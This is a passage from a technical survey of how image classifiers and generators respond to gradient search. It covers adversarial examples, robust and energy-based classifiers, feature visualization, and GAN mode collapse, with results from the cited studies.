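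At each step, the program makes 32 copies of the image, shifts each one by up to 56 pixels in either direction, and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. It works on a 336 × 336 image to leave room for the shifts, and keeps the central 224 × 224 pixels at the end. It averages the gradient over these copies and over three CLIP models, although Fort and Whitaker found that one model was enough and three helped only marginally.

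The finest layer can represent any image by itself, including static, so the layers do not rule out any image. Fort and Whitaker say they have no complete theory of why the method works, but part of the reason is probably that the layers change the effective step size. If brightening a large area would raise the score, the coarse layers combine the gradients from all its pixels and move the whole area together. Static requires opposite changes in neighbouring pixels, and these largely cancel in the coarse layers. A hundred steps therefore move the image much further toward large shapes than toward static. As in the worked example, the outcome depends on how step size is measured.

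The main ablation tested the method with parts removed. Optimizing the pixels directly produced noise-like patterns. Adding the shifts, the noise and the three models produced some structure but no coherent picture, and adding the layers as well produced a natural-looking image. This supports the claim that constraining the search can produce a valid example instead of an exploit, without changing the classifier.

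However, the evidence is mostly visual. Fort and Whitaker show volcanoes, winter streets and recognizable but imperfect flags, but they report no ratings by independent viewers and no success rate over a fixed set of prompts. Their one statistical check is the power spectrum, which describes how an image's contrast is divided between coarse and fine detail. In natural images, power is roughly proportional to the inverse square of spatial frequency, and the same is true of the generated images. But it can also be true of a random cloudy texture, so the check doesn't show that an image depicts anything.

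CLIP gives high scores to images that spell out the requested words, so Fort and Whitaker subtracted a weighted score for the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" to discourage writing. They subtracted another for "multiple exposure" to keep the image from combining several pictures. The layers evidently do not prevent every exploit or composite, and a person has to notice the remaining ones. The choice of classifier also matters, since some CLIP models were "particularly bad" as generators for no obvious reason.

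### Realistic images that a classifier gets wrong

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) tested whether requiring realistic images is enough to prevent exploits, by searching for exploits among the images a generator can produce. Their generator took a class and a list of random numbers as input. They fixed the class, for example the digit 3, and searched over the random numbers for an image that a target classifier would call something else. The search had to stay close to a random starting point, and a separate classifier, trained together with the generator, had to keep classifying the image as a 3.

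Five workers then labelled each image, and the majority label was used. This procedure gave the correct answer for 99.6% of real digits. The target classifiers had either been trained to resist small pixel changes or had mathematical guarantees against them. For two classifiers with guarantees, people assigned 86.6% and 88.8% of the misclassified images to the digit the generator was meant to draw. For specially trained classifiers of digits, house numbers and faces, the figures were 85.2%, 84.2% and 91.1%. The generator often failed on the digit 1, where people agreed with the intended label only about half the time.

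An image that people see as a 3 and the classifier labels an 8 is a valid 3, but it is an exploit if the search was for an 8. The prior kept the search among plausible digits but did not make the classifier label them correctly. Song and colleagues explain this with a version of the linear account, in which small changes to many of the generator's input values add up, as small changes to many pixels do.

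These exploits are rare unless someone looks for them. *Deceptive Diffusion* (2024) trained a diffusion model, which is another kind of image generator, to draw handwritten digits, and a classifier gave the intended label to 99.5% of its ordinary samples. Most of Song's images fooled only the classifier they were made to fool. Five other digit classifiers each correctly labelled between 77.1% and 95.1% of the images that people had accepted as valid, so a second classifier would have caught most of the errors.

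The images were not perfectly realistic either. People shown one next to a real digit picked out the generated one 76.8% or 78.2% of the time, depending on which classifier the search had targeted; guessing would give 50%. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, argue that earlier studies of this kind, including Song's, were too weak statistically to support claims about realism. In their own study of 346 people, none of six newer attacks produced changes that escaped notice. But they tested altered photographs rather than images generated from scratch, and asked whether people could detect the alteration. An image can look altered and still clearly show a 3, so their criticism does not undermine the main result.

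### Whether the pictures show what the network uses

A visualization may also look right to people while the network processes it quite differently from a photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (*Don't trust your eyes*, 2023) first showed that someone can cause this deliberately. They gave a classifier a small added circuit that detects whether the input is a photograph or a visualization in progress and switches a unit's behaviour accordingly. The visualization of a unit that responded to feathers in photographs could then show a doughnut. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

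They then tested an unmodified network, Inception-V1, using visualizations from a popular method that relies on hand-made constraints. At each layer, they compared the pattern of activity produced by a class's visualization with the pattern produced by real photographs of that class. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers. In many of these layers, the activity for cat photographs was no more similar to the activity for a "cat" visualization than to the activity for photographs of pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

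Geirhos and colleagues also found that visualizations usually activate units much more strongly than any natural image does. Measured by the network's response, these pictures are therefore more extreme than real members of the category rather than typical of it. They did not test pictures from a learned generator, so the result may not apply to those.

They concluded that more reliable visualizations would require either strong assumptions about the network or a radical departure from maximizing activation. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) instead records how strongly each feature responds across real photographs of the class, then optimizes a new image to produce a similar distribution of responses. In ordinary activation maximization, a repeated pattern raises the score because it produces many strong responses. Here it counts as an error unless the photographs contain the same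 repetition. *VITAL* reports more understandable pictures than earlier methods, based on automatic measures and a study with human participants, although complex spatial arrangements remain difficult. The method gets closer to a prototype because it no longer looks for the highest score, but it needs real examples of the class to establish what is typical.

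## Gradient ascent on classifiers trained or built to be robust

The methods in the last section mostly left the classifier alone and restricted the image. Changing the classifier can also make gradient ascent produce visible features of the category instead of static, even when the search over raw pixels is almost unrestricted. This was an unexpected benefit of security research, in which engineers trained classifiers to resist small deliberate changes to an image.

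### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its average loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Adversarial training instead minimizes the worst loss within a small distance of each training image:

minimize the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training image, y is its label, δ is a change to the pixels, and ε is the largest change allowed. At each training step, the program runs a few steps of gradient ascent on the image to find a change that raises the loss as much as possible, then updates the weights so that the network gives the altered image its correct label. Adversarial training therefore makes new exploits against the current weights at every step, whereas retraining with a fooling class used fixed batches of them.

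The flawed classifier in the worked example has 10,000 small false weights. Suppose an attacker can move every coordinate by 0.1. This lowers the log-odds of the correct category by 0.2 through x and by 10 through the irrelevant coordinates, so the classifier gets practically every input wrong. With the false weights set to zero, the error rate under the same attack is about 18%, so adversarial training would remove the false weights.

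It would also lower the weight on x from 2 to 1.8, but the score would still rise without limit as x increases. In this example, adversarial training removes the exploits but leaves the most confident example as extreme as before.

### One classifier as an image generator

*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet this way. The limit ε was a Euclidean distance of 3, or about 2 of the 255 brightness levels if the change is spread evenly over the image.

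To generate a picture of a class, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to the photographs of that class and drew a starting image from it, which is a blur with roughly the right colours in the right places. They then ran 60 steps of gradient ascent on the class probability, staying within a distance of 40 from the starting image, which allows an average change of about 26 brightness levels per pixel. They used no generator network and no penalty for unrealistic images. The randomly selected results they show are varied and mostly recognizable.

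They evaluated the pictures with two standard metrics, both based on the Inception classifier. The Inception Score is

exp( average over x of KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y) ) )

where p(y | x) is Inception's prediction for one image and p(y) is its average prediction over all the images. The score is high when Inception is confident about each image and the set covers many classes evenly. With 1,000 classes it cannot exceed 1,000. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated images with real ones. It takes the activity in a late layer of Inception, fits a Gaussian to each set, and measures how far apart the means and covariances are, so lower is better.

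The robust classifier's pictures had an Inception Score of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, then the leading image generator, and 331.9 for the training photographs. But on FID, where lower is better, the robust classifier scored 36.0 and BigGAN 7.4. The pictures are easy to classify but are not distributed like real ones. Santurkar and colleagues plausibly attribute the high Inception Score to the pictures being essentially adversarial examples. Such examples tend to carry over from one classifier to another, so they produce the confident predictions that the Inception Score measures. A high Inception Score is thus weak evidence here, because it is computed with another classifier trained on the same photographs. On CIFAR-10, the robust classifier's Inception Score was lower than BigGAN's, at 7.5 compared with 9.22.

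The classifier used to generate these pictures was only 45% accurate, whereas LeNet was over 99% accurate and easy to fool. Accuracy on ordinary images is evidently a poor predictor of what a search will find.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation for robust classifiers' drawing ability and lost accuracy in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if the correlation survives any small change an attacker can make. The shape of a dog's head is robust, but a faint texture may be useful without being robust, because an attacker can reverse it without anyone noticing.

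"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether non-robust features help predict the class of ordinary photographs. It used an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier to alter each training image very slightly, so that the classifier assigned the image to a randomly chosen class, and then relabelled the image with that class. Nearly all the new labels looked wrong to a person. Yet a new network trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that predict the class in ordinary photographs.

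This makes the worked example too simple in one respect. Its 10,000 extra coordinates were pure noise, so ignoring them didn't reduce accuracy. A real classifier has to give up some useful evidence to become robust, which is part of why its accuracy falls. The evidence it still uses takes a large change in the input to produce, and people can usually see a large change. Because some of the evidence it gives up is useful, some exploits contain genuine statistical evidence for their category. They still count as exploits because this report judges examples by what people recognize.

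### Gradients along the data manifold

A classifier has perceptually aligned gradients when following its gradient adds features that people associate with the class. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) connects this property to the data manifold, the set of realistic images. Some small changes to a realistic image lead to other realistic images, and the rest lead off the manifold. The paper proves that a model's gradient lies along the manifold exactly when the model is much less sensitive to small random noise off the manifold than to small random noise overall.

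The proof is short. For a tiny change u, the output f changes by about ∇f · u. If u is random noise of equal strength in every direction, the average squared change in the output is proportional to ‖∇f‖². If we keep only the part of the noise that points off the manifold, the average is proportional to ‖∇f_off‖², where ∇f_off is the part of the gradient pointing the same way. So

off-manifold sensitivity / total sensitivity = ‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

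The left side measures robustness and the right side measures how far the gradient departs from the manifold. In the worked example, if we treat the irrelevant coordinates as off the manifold, the ratio is 1/(4 + 1), or one fifth, which is also the share of the score from plain gradient ascent that was false.

The two sides are nearly the same quantity, so the theorem doesn't explain why adversarial training lowers it. The training limits changes in all directions equally and uses no information about where the manifold is. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart, while sensitivity off the manifold only adds to the loss under attack. They say they cannot prove this rigorously, but their measurements agree with it.

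They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with increasing amounts of robustness, using several methods, and found three regimes:

- With weak robustness, the classifiers were accurate but more sensitive off the manifold than along it, and their gradients looked like noise.
- With an intermediate amount, off-manifold sensitivity fell below on-manifold sensitivity, which had barely changed. The gradients most resembled those of a diffusion model trained on the same kind of images. They call this regime "Bayes-aligned".
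- With excessive robustness, the classifiers also became insensitive to changes along the manifold. Accuracy dropped steeply and the gradients lost their resemblance to the diffusion model's.

A second theorem concerns the gradient of a perfect classifier. If cats and dogs appear against the same variety of backgrounds, so that the background doesn't help predict the label, this gradient changes only the animal. Gradient ascent would add whiskers to a cat but would never add a sofa behind it. So even ideal gradients supply only what distinguishes a category, and the rest of the picture has to come from elsewhere. In the experiment by Santurkar and colleagues, it came partly from the Gaussian starting images.

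### Smoothing

Randomized smoothing can also produce such gradients. It replaces a classifier's score for an image with its average score over many noisy copies of that image. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) applied it to a network they had trained on photographs with added noise, but not on adversarial examples. At each step of the search, they averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies.

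An ordinary network produced a grainy version of the starting image, while the smoothed one produced recognizable features of the target class. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1.0, on pixel values from 0 to 1, the search tended to produce one coherent object. At 0.25, it scattered parts of the object around the picture, and at an intermediate setting one picture still contained several overlapping solar dishes. Strong noise probably hides everything except large shapes, so only a large shape can raise the average score. More noise also makes the classifier less accurate.

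Direct Ascent Synthesis also averaged gradients over noisy copies of the image. The paper counts this averaging as part of the search, but one could equally say that it was searching a smoothed classifier. Both this paper and Kaur and colleagues show example pictures without ratings, which weakens their evidence.

### From features to prototypes

In *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, Krotov and Hopfield (2017) got similar results by changing the form of the classifier. An associative memory stores patterns and responds to an input according to how much it overlaps with each one. Theirs learned 2,000 patterns from the MNIST digits. Its energy function determines how strongly each pattern counts. The function sets negative overlaps to zero and raises each pattern's overlap with the input to a power n. The network then chooses a digit by comparing the resulting totals.

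Many patterns contribute to each decision when the power n is low, but the best match dominates when n is high. If two patterns overlap with an input by 10 and 9, the first contributes about 1.2 times as much as the second at n = 2 and about 24 times as much at n = 30. The power also changes what the network learns. At n = 2 or 3, the stored patterns were features such as fragments of strokes, each useful for several digits. At n = 20 or 30, most were whole digits, which Krotov and Hopfield call prototypes, though they were not copies of single training images.

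Following the gradient from random noise toward each digit produced speckled static at low powers n and plausible handwritten digits at high powers. Test error was about the same throughout, at 1.51% for n = 2 and 1.80% for n = 30.

The difference makes sense because when a score is the sum of many small contributions, a search can collect them in any arrangement, as it did with the 10,000 false weights and the misplaced legs of the king crab. When one whole pattern dominates the score, the search can raise it only by making the image more like that pattern. This result is the most direct evidence so far that a search can find a prototype without a prior on the image, although the classifier must already store prototypes. MNIST digits are small, centred and alike, so 2,000 patterns cover them well, but photographs of lions would need far more.

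### Classifiers read as energy-based models

All of these classifiers still estimate p(y | x), whose maximum need not be typical. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed how to get an estimate of p(x) from the same network. A classifier computes a raw score f_y(x) for each class y and converts the scores into probabilities. They propose reading the raw scores as a joint distribution:

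p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the total 1. The negative of the raw score is called the energy, and low energy means high probability. Summing over the classes gives p(x), the probability of the image itself.

In an ordinary classifier, this p(x) is meaningless because training doesn't determine it. Adding the same amount to every class's score changes p(x) but not the class probabilities. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) recounts that, for a similar reason, an ordinary classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy. This is one argument for using robust classifiers to guide diffusion models.

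Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model*, argue that adversarial training does shape p(x). Training the joint distribution properly requires generating images that are probable under the model and correcting the model on them. Ordinary training uses real photographs instead. Adversarial training uses adversarial examples, which work as a biased sample of images probable under the model because the steps that make them partly raise its p(x).

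This reading also bears on which score to maximize. The logarithm of the confidence is

log p(y | x) = f_y(x) − log Σ exp(f_k(x))

where the sum runs over all classes k. Its last term is log p(x) up to a constant, so a search for confidence actively lowers the model's estimate of how probable the image is. Wang and colleagues got better pictures by dropping that term, and report a further improvement from adding it with the opposite sign. Kaur and colleagues also found that maximizing the raw class score gave more convincing pictures, as Simonyan and colleagues had with an ordinary network.

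Training the joint distribution directly has proved difficult. *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* (Knopov, 2026) repeated the method of Grathwohl and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and matched its accuracy, but all four training runs collapsed after 115 to 132 passes through the data. The estimate of p(x) was also unreliable. At five of seven checkpoints in one run, the network on average assigned a higher probability to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of photographs it was trained on.

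Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, avoided the instability by adding a second task to the training of an adversarially trained classifier. They take photographs of things outside the known classes, change them by gradient steps that raise the model's p(x), and train the network to give the results a low p(x) and real training images a high one. To generate a picture, they start from another such photograph and follow the gradient toward a class. The table shows three ImageNet networks before and after the longest version of this extra training.

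| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | FID before | FID after | Search steps before | Search steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.91% | 55.96% | 15.12 | 5.28 | 13 | 14 |
| WRN-50-4 | 71.25% | 58.78% | 37.33 | 4.94 | 12 | 19 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.25% | 75.78% | 44.46 | 3.29 | 0 | 36 |

An FID of 3.29 is better than that of some well-known diffusion models, though the best specialized generators do better still. The zero in the last row apparently means that no amount of gradient ascent on the original ConvNeXt-L improved on the starting photographs, so 44.46 is the distance between ImageNet and those photographs, which show other things. That network was robust and the most accurate of the three, so robustness alone was not enough to make it a good generator.

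Starting from photographs instead of random noise also helps. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues report an FID of 7.57 with photographs and 13.72 with noise.

Even so, the method does not optimize for typical images. Yin and colleagues show that their ideal model gives every realistic image the same p(x), so it distinguishes realistic images from unrealistic ones but not common images from rare ones. Among realistic images, the class score then depends only on p(y | x), and the search still favours the ones that are easiest to classify. Pictures from the WRN-50-4 had an Inception Score of 358.0, higher than the 331.9 that Santurkar and colleagues measured for real photographs. The two groups may have calculated the score somewhat differently, but we would expect a higher score if many of the pictures are extreme examples.

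### A test with people

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers' own judgments of images or from scores from Inception. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) had people classify the images. They used gradient ascent to change a photograph from one of nine categories, such as dogs or crabs, toward another category. Participants saw the result for a fifth of a second and chose among the nine categories.

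The changes to the images had a Euclidean size of at most 30. The study's supplement, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, gives a median distance of about 132 between two natural images. Random noise of size 30 hardly affects what people report, but when the changes were made using a robust ResNet-50, people chose the intended new category 60% of the time, versus about 11% expected from guessing. Changes made using an ordinary ResNet-50 had no such effect, and neither did blending in a real photograph of the new category within the same limit.

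The classifier's training covered changes only up to size 3, but its gradients stayed meaningful to people at ten times that size. Changes made using a classifier trained with a limit of 1 affected people less, and those made using one trained with a limit of 10 had to be larger for the same effect, which fits the three regimes. When the search started from pure noise, people chose the target 70% of the time, but they had only nine options and could pick "crab" because nothing else fit. For some categories, the images were often unconvincing.

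### Whether adversarial training only patches symptoms

Critics of adversarial training object that it makes a classifier ignore particular features that attackers have used, without teaching it what belongs to the category. They also say it assumes that every image within distance ε of a photograph deserves the photograph's label. This assumption is safe for tiny changes but false for larger ones, since participants in Gaziv and colleagues' study saw a new animal after a change of size 30. We therefore can't protect a classifier against a long search just by raising ε, because the classifier would learn wrong labels. Someone would have to label the strange images that the search finds.

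Several results support the critics. Santurkar and colleagues adversarially trained a classifier to tell horses from zebras, limiting how much each pixel could change, and tried to use it to turn zebras into horses. The conversion failed, apparently because the classifier associated horses with blue sky. Blue sky is a robust feature, since an attacker cannot fake it with a small change, so adversarial training does not teach the classifier to ignore it. Protection against one kind of change may also carry over poorly to another. The original ConvNeXt-L was trained against changes limited per pixel. Under attacks limited by Euclidean distance, it classified only 33.38% of images correctly, compared with 45.86% for the less accurate WRN-50-4, which was trained against that kind of attack.

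The best evidence against the objection is that large changes to the image produce visible features. If adversarial training only blocked the small patterns it included, a search allowed to change the image ten times as much should find other noise that the classifier scores highly. Salvatore and colleagues also found that the region of high confidence lies further from random images in more robust networks, so a search has to change the image more to reach it. But most of those searches still ended in noise, so the distance had not grown enough to rule out exploits.

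In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked for exploits among images that the generator BigGAN can produce. They compared four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers in pairs. For each pair, they searched for BigGAN inputs that produce an image one classifier would confidently call, for example, a lion and the other a race car. Ten people then chose between the two labels for each of 1,008 images.

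Each classifier agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because the two classifiers in a pair always disagree and a person can side with only one. But a classifier that categorized images as people do would have scored about 86%, which is how often participants matched the majority of the other participants. So most of these images had a clear human answer, and one robust classifier had confidently given the other answer.

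Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training constrains a classifier only in small neighbourhoods around photographs, and doesn't directly guide where the boundaries between categories should run elsewhere. I think this is also the right reading of the objection, because the training fixes a real fault near photographs but leaves the boundaries elsewhere to chance.

They also tested 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. The classifiers that resisted attacks better did not agree with people more often. On average, the 17 classifiers matched an individual participant's choice 67.3% of the time, while two participants matched each other 81.3% of the time. A second robust classifier would therefore catch some of the exploits found against the first, but fewer than a person would.

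## Generative adversarial networks and the examples their classifiers reward

Adversarial training corrects a classifier's errors on images close to real photographs, but a long search soon moves beyond those images. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, corrects the classifier on the images the search is currently producing. One network, the generator, learns to turn random numbers into images. The other, a classifier called the discriminator, learns to tell those images from real ones, so its target category is "real". The program retrains the discriminator thousands of times while the generator is learning.

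### The two-player game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. The discriminator D outputs the probability that an image x is real, and the generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). Both networks train on the same quantity, in opposite directions:

min over G, max over D of [ average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated images ]

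The discriminator raises this quantity by giving real images high scores and generated images low ones. The generator lowers it by producing images that score high. In each round, the program updates the discriminator for one or more steps while the generator stays fixed, then updates the generator for one step. (In practice the generator often maximizes log D(G(z)) instead, because the original objective gives it almost no gradient early on, when the discriminator confidently rejects everything.)

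For any fixed generator, we can work out the best possible discriminator. At a given x, a score of y contributes p_data(x) × log y + p_generator(x) × log(1 − y), and this is highest at

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_generator(x))

This is Bayes' rule for two equally common categories, real and generated. The log-odds that an image x is real are log(p_data(x) / p_generator(x)), so the discriminator measures how much more often the image occurs in the data than in the generator's output.

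With this discriminator, the generator's objective equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between the data distribution and the generator's distribution and is zero only when they are identical. At the optimum, the generator therefore produces each kind of image as often as it appears in the data, and the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere. This result assumes that the networks have unlimited capacity and that the discriminator is always optimal for the current generator.

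### The best output against a frozen discriminator

If we freeze the discriminator, every image has a fixed score, and the generator's objective is the average score of its output. That average is highest when the generator produces only the highest-scoring image. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) states the general result that any distribution confined to the top-scoring point, or to several points tied for the top score, is optimal. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* that every generator update in ordinary GAN training is a partial collapse toward a single point.

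That point depends on the generator's current mistakes. Suppose the real data follow a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 1. If the generator's output is too spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.25, the correct log-odds of "real" are 0.22 − 0.18x². These peak at 0, the centre of the data, so the highest-scoring output is a prototype. If the output is too narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the log-odds are −0.22 + 0.28x². These rise without limit in both directions, so the score favours outputs that are as extreme as possible. A perfect discriminator gives its highest score to whatever the generator most underproduces relative to the real data. Here too, the example classified most confidently depends on the alternatives, which are now the generator's own output and keep changing.

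An imperfect discriminator may also give its highest score to an exploit. Retraining deals with all of these cases in the same way. Once the generator produces many copies of one image, p_generator is large for that image, and the retrained discriminator gives it a lower score.

### Collapse and cycling between two clusters

Removing one reward can create another. Suppose half the real images belong to a left cluster and half to a right one, and the generator makes 60% left images. Each round, we train the discriminator to its optimum, freeze it, and then train the generator to its best response.

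| Round | Generated images in left cluster | Score of left | Score of right | Generator's best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.455 | 0.556 | All right |
| 2 | 0% | 1 | 0.333 | All left |
| 3 | 100% | 0.333 | 1 | All right |
| 4 | 0% | 1 | 0.333 | All left |

The generator never settles, and after the first round it makes only one kind of image at a time. This loss of variety is called mode collapse. The discriminator in the example is perfect at every round, so both problems come from the size of the generator's steps. If the generator took small steps and the discriminator kept up, the share of left images would fall from 60% to 50% and stay there, because both clusters would then score ½.

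Metz and colleagues saw the same cycling in a trained GAN whose data formed eight clusters in a circle. The generator moved from cluster to cluster and never put much of its output in more than one at a time. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) relates this to the order in which the generator and discriminator are optimized. The best generator matches the data if the discriminator is optimized for each generator, but if the generator is optimized for each discriminator, it maps every input z to the same point. Alternating gradient steps do not clearly favour either order, and they often behave like the, second. Complete collapse is rare in practice, but partial collapse is common. For example, a generator may make many pictures of the same dog.

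To remedy this, Metz and colleagues calculate how the discriminator would respond over its next few updates and include that response in the generator's gradient. With ten such steps, the generator covered all eight clusters. They also tested the method on images that combine three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. Looking ahead raised the number of combinations the generator produced from about 31 to 327 when the discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size, and from 628 to 817 when it was half the generator's size. Doubling the discriminator's size helped more than looking ahead did, perhaps because a larger discriminator can track more of the generator's output.

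### Whether collapsed output is typical

Metz and colleagues suggest that dropping clusters generally improves how samples look, since the generator can concentrate on the most common clusters, which are by definition more typical. But the theory gives no reason to expect a collapsed generator to keep the most common cluster, because the discriminator rewards what the generator underproduces.

Odena, Olah and Shlens (2017) provide the best evidence on this question in *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*. They trained 100 GANs, each on ten ImageNet classes, and measured the similarity between pairs of generated images of the same class on a scale from 0 to 1. They used the score of the least varied class of real photographs, 0.25, as the threshold for low diversity, and 153 of the 1,000 generated classes reached it. They measured recognizability as the share of images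 that the Inception classifier assigned to the intended class.

In 74% of the low-diversity classes, Inception recognized 1% of the images or fewer, compared with only 22% of the other classes. A generator that had memorized one good photograph per class would have scored very well on this test, so the generator cannot have been repeating good examples in most of the low-diversity classes.

This result comes from GANs that were poor by later standards, with an average recognition rate of 10.1%, compared with 81% for real photographs at the same resolution. The data also show only a correlation, and both problems may occur because a class is hard to generate. Odena and colleagues describe collapse as output of "a single prototype that maximally fools the discriminator", but their own figures suggest that "prototype" is usually the wrong word if it means a clear, central example, as it does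 in psychology.

### Adding a classifier for the category

Odena and colleagues designed the auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), which gives the discriminator an additional output that predicts the image's class. The generator receives a class label along with its random numbers, and is trained to make an image that looks real and that the class output confidently assigns to that label. When Odena and colleagues increased the number of classes per AC-GAN from 10 to 100, the images quickly became less varied.

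Gong, Xu and colleagues (2019) prove in *Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN* that the class reward biases the generator even when the discriminator works perfectly. Their theorem assumes that the generated images, pooled across classes, match the distribution of real images exactly. The generator with the highest class reward then gives each image the label that is most probable under the classifier, so each class stays inside its own decision region and any overlap between classes disappears.

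With the earlier pair of bell curves, centred on 1 for category A and −1 for B, the generator's A examples would all lie above x = 0. It would label everything below 0 as B, even though about 16% of real A members lie there. Its A examples would be shifted mildly away from B, with a mean of 1.17 instead of 1, and their standard deviation would be 0.80 instead of 1. A search for class confidence alone would push x outward without limit, but the generator can't do this because it must also match the real images overall.

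AC-GAN's bias comes from omitting an entropy term. The generator receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the intended label. At x = 0.5, a perfect classifier gives A a probability of 0.73. A faithful generator would label images there A 73% of the time and B 27% of the time, for an average penalty of 0.58. Labelling them all A reduces the penalty to 0.31. The 0.58 is the entropy of the correct mixture, meaning the uncertainty about the label in real data at that point. Subtracting each strategy's own entropy from its penalty would leave 0 for the faithful mixture and 0.31 for the constant label, so the faithful mixture would have the lower penalty.

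Gong and colleagues estimate the missing term with a second classifier, the "twin", which learns to guess the labels of generated images only. They penalize the generator when the twin guesses correctly. To test the repair, they made one group of handwritten digits from equal numbers of 0s and 1s, and another from equal numbers of 0s and 2s. As they increased the weight on the class reward, AC-GAN produced fewer 0s, because a 0 is weak evidence for either group. The repaired version kept producing 0s about half the time. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the repair lowered FID from 82.45 to 7.22.

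The theorem explains the loss of overlap better than it explains the near-identical images that AC-GANs often produce, because it assumes that all the generated images together match the data, which means they must be as varied as the data. Hou, Cao and colleagues (2022) show in *Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier* that AC-GAN's class reward also includes a term that pushes the generator's overall distribution away from the real one, which the discriminator has to counteract. The twin classifier fixes the entropy problem but does not remove this term.

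Hou and colleagues attribute the problem to the class classifier having no information about what the generator produces. The classifier learns the correct class probabilities for real images and is effectively a fixed target after that. In the original AC-GAN, the classifier does train on generated images, but each is labeled with the class the generator was meant to produce, so the classifier learns to label badly generated lions as lions. Retraining a classifier on the output of a search helps only if the new labels identify what is wrong with that output. Hou and colleagues therefore give the classifier two outputs per class, such as "real lion" and "generated lion", and reward the generator for raising the first relative to the second. They prove that with an optimal classifier of this kind, the generator's best strategy is to match the distribution of real image-label pairs.

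With faces, collapse did move toward the centre of a category. Gong and colleagues trained an AC-GAN on photographs of 200 people, and it produced very similar images of each person, close to what they call the class centre. But its Inception Score, computed with a classifier trained on faces, was only 27.81, while the more varied images from the repaired version scored 48.94. So the central faces were apparently not easier to identify.

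### Choosing typical outputs after training

Someone who wants typical images can also select them from a trained generator. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018), which introduced BigGAN, does this with the "truncation trick". During training, BigGAN's random inputs come from a bell curve centred on 0. After training, the trick redraws any input number whose magnitude exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold moves the inputs toward 0, where their density is highest, and makes the images within each class more alike. This selection doesn't use a classifier. The table shows the results for 256 × 256-pixel images.

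| Truncation setting | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 142.3 |
| Best FID | 7.7 | 178.0 |
| Inception Score equal to that of real photographs | 9.3 | 233.1 |
| Highest Inception Score | 25 | 291 |

Truncation keeps the generator's inputs near the centre of their distribution. A little truncation makes the images easier to classify and improves FID, which penalizes missing variety. With more truncation, the images become easier to classify than real photographs, but FID gets much worse. High confidence here comes from inputs near the centre, whereas in the earlier searches it often came from extreme images.

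Some of Brock and colleagues' larger models, however, produced saturated, damaged images from inputs near 0. The generator almost never receives such inputs during training, because a list of 140 random numbers, as BigGAN uses at this size, typically lies about 12 units from the origin. Adding a penalty that encourages a smooth generator raised the share of models that worked with truncation from 16% to 60%. When they trained BigGAN on a much larger and more varied collection of photographs, the Inception Score usually peaked at a moderate threshold instead of near 0. They suspect that variety within the classes is part of the reason. This fits the earlier finding that activation maximization works best for categories with a common central form.

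The discriminator can help select outputs too, provided that the selection weights images by their scores instead of simply keeping the highest. Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, accept each generated image with probability

exp(d(x) − d_max)

where d(x) is the discriminator's log-odds for the image and d_max is the highest log-odds of any image. In the first round of the two-cluster example, this accepts every right image and two thirds of the left ones. The accepted images are then split equally between the clusters, like the data. If we instead kept only images scoring above ½, all the left images would disappear, even though half of the real images are in the left cluster.

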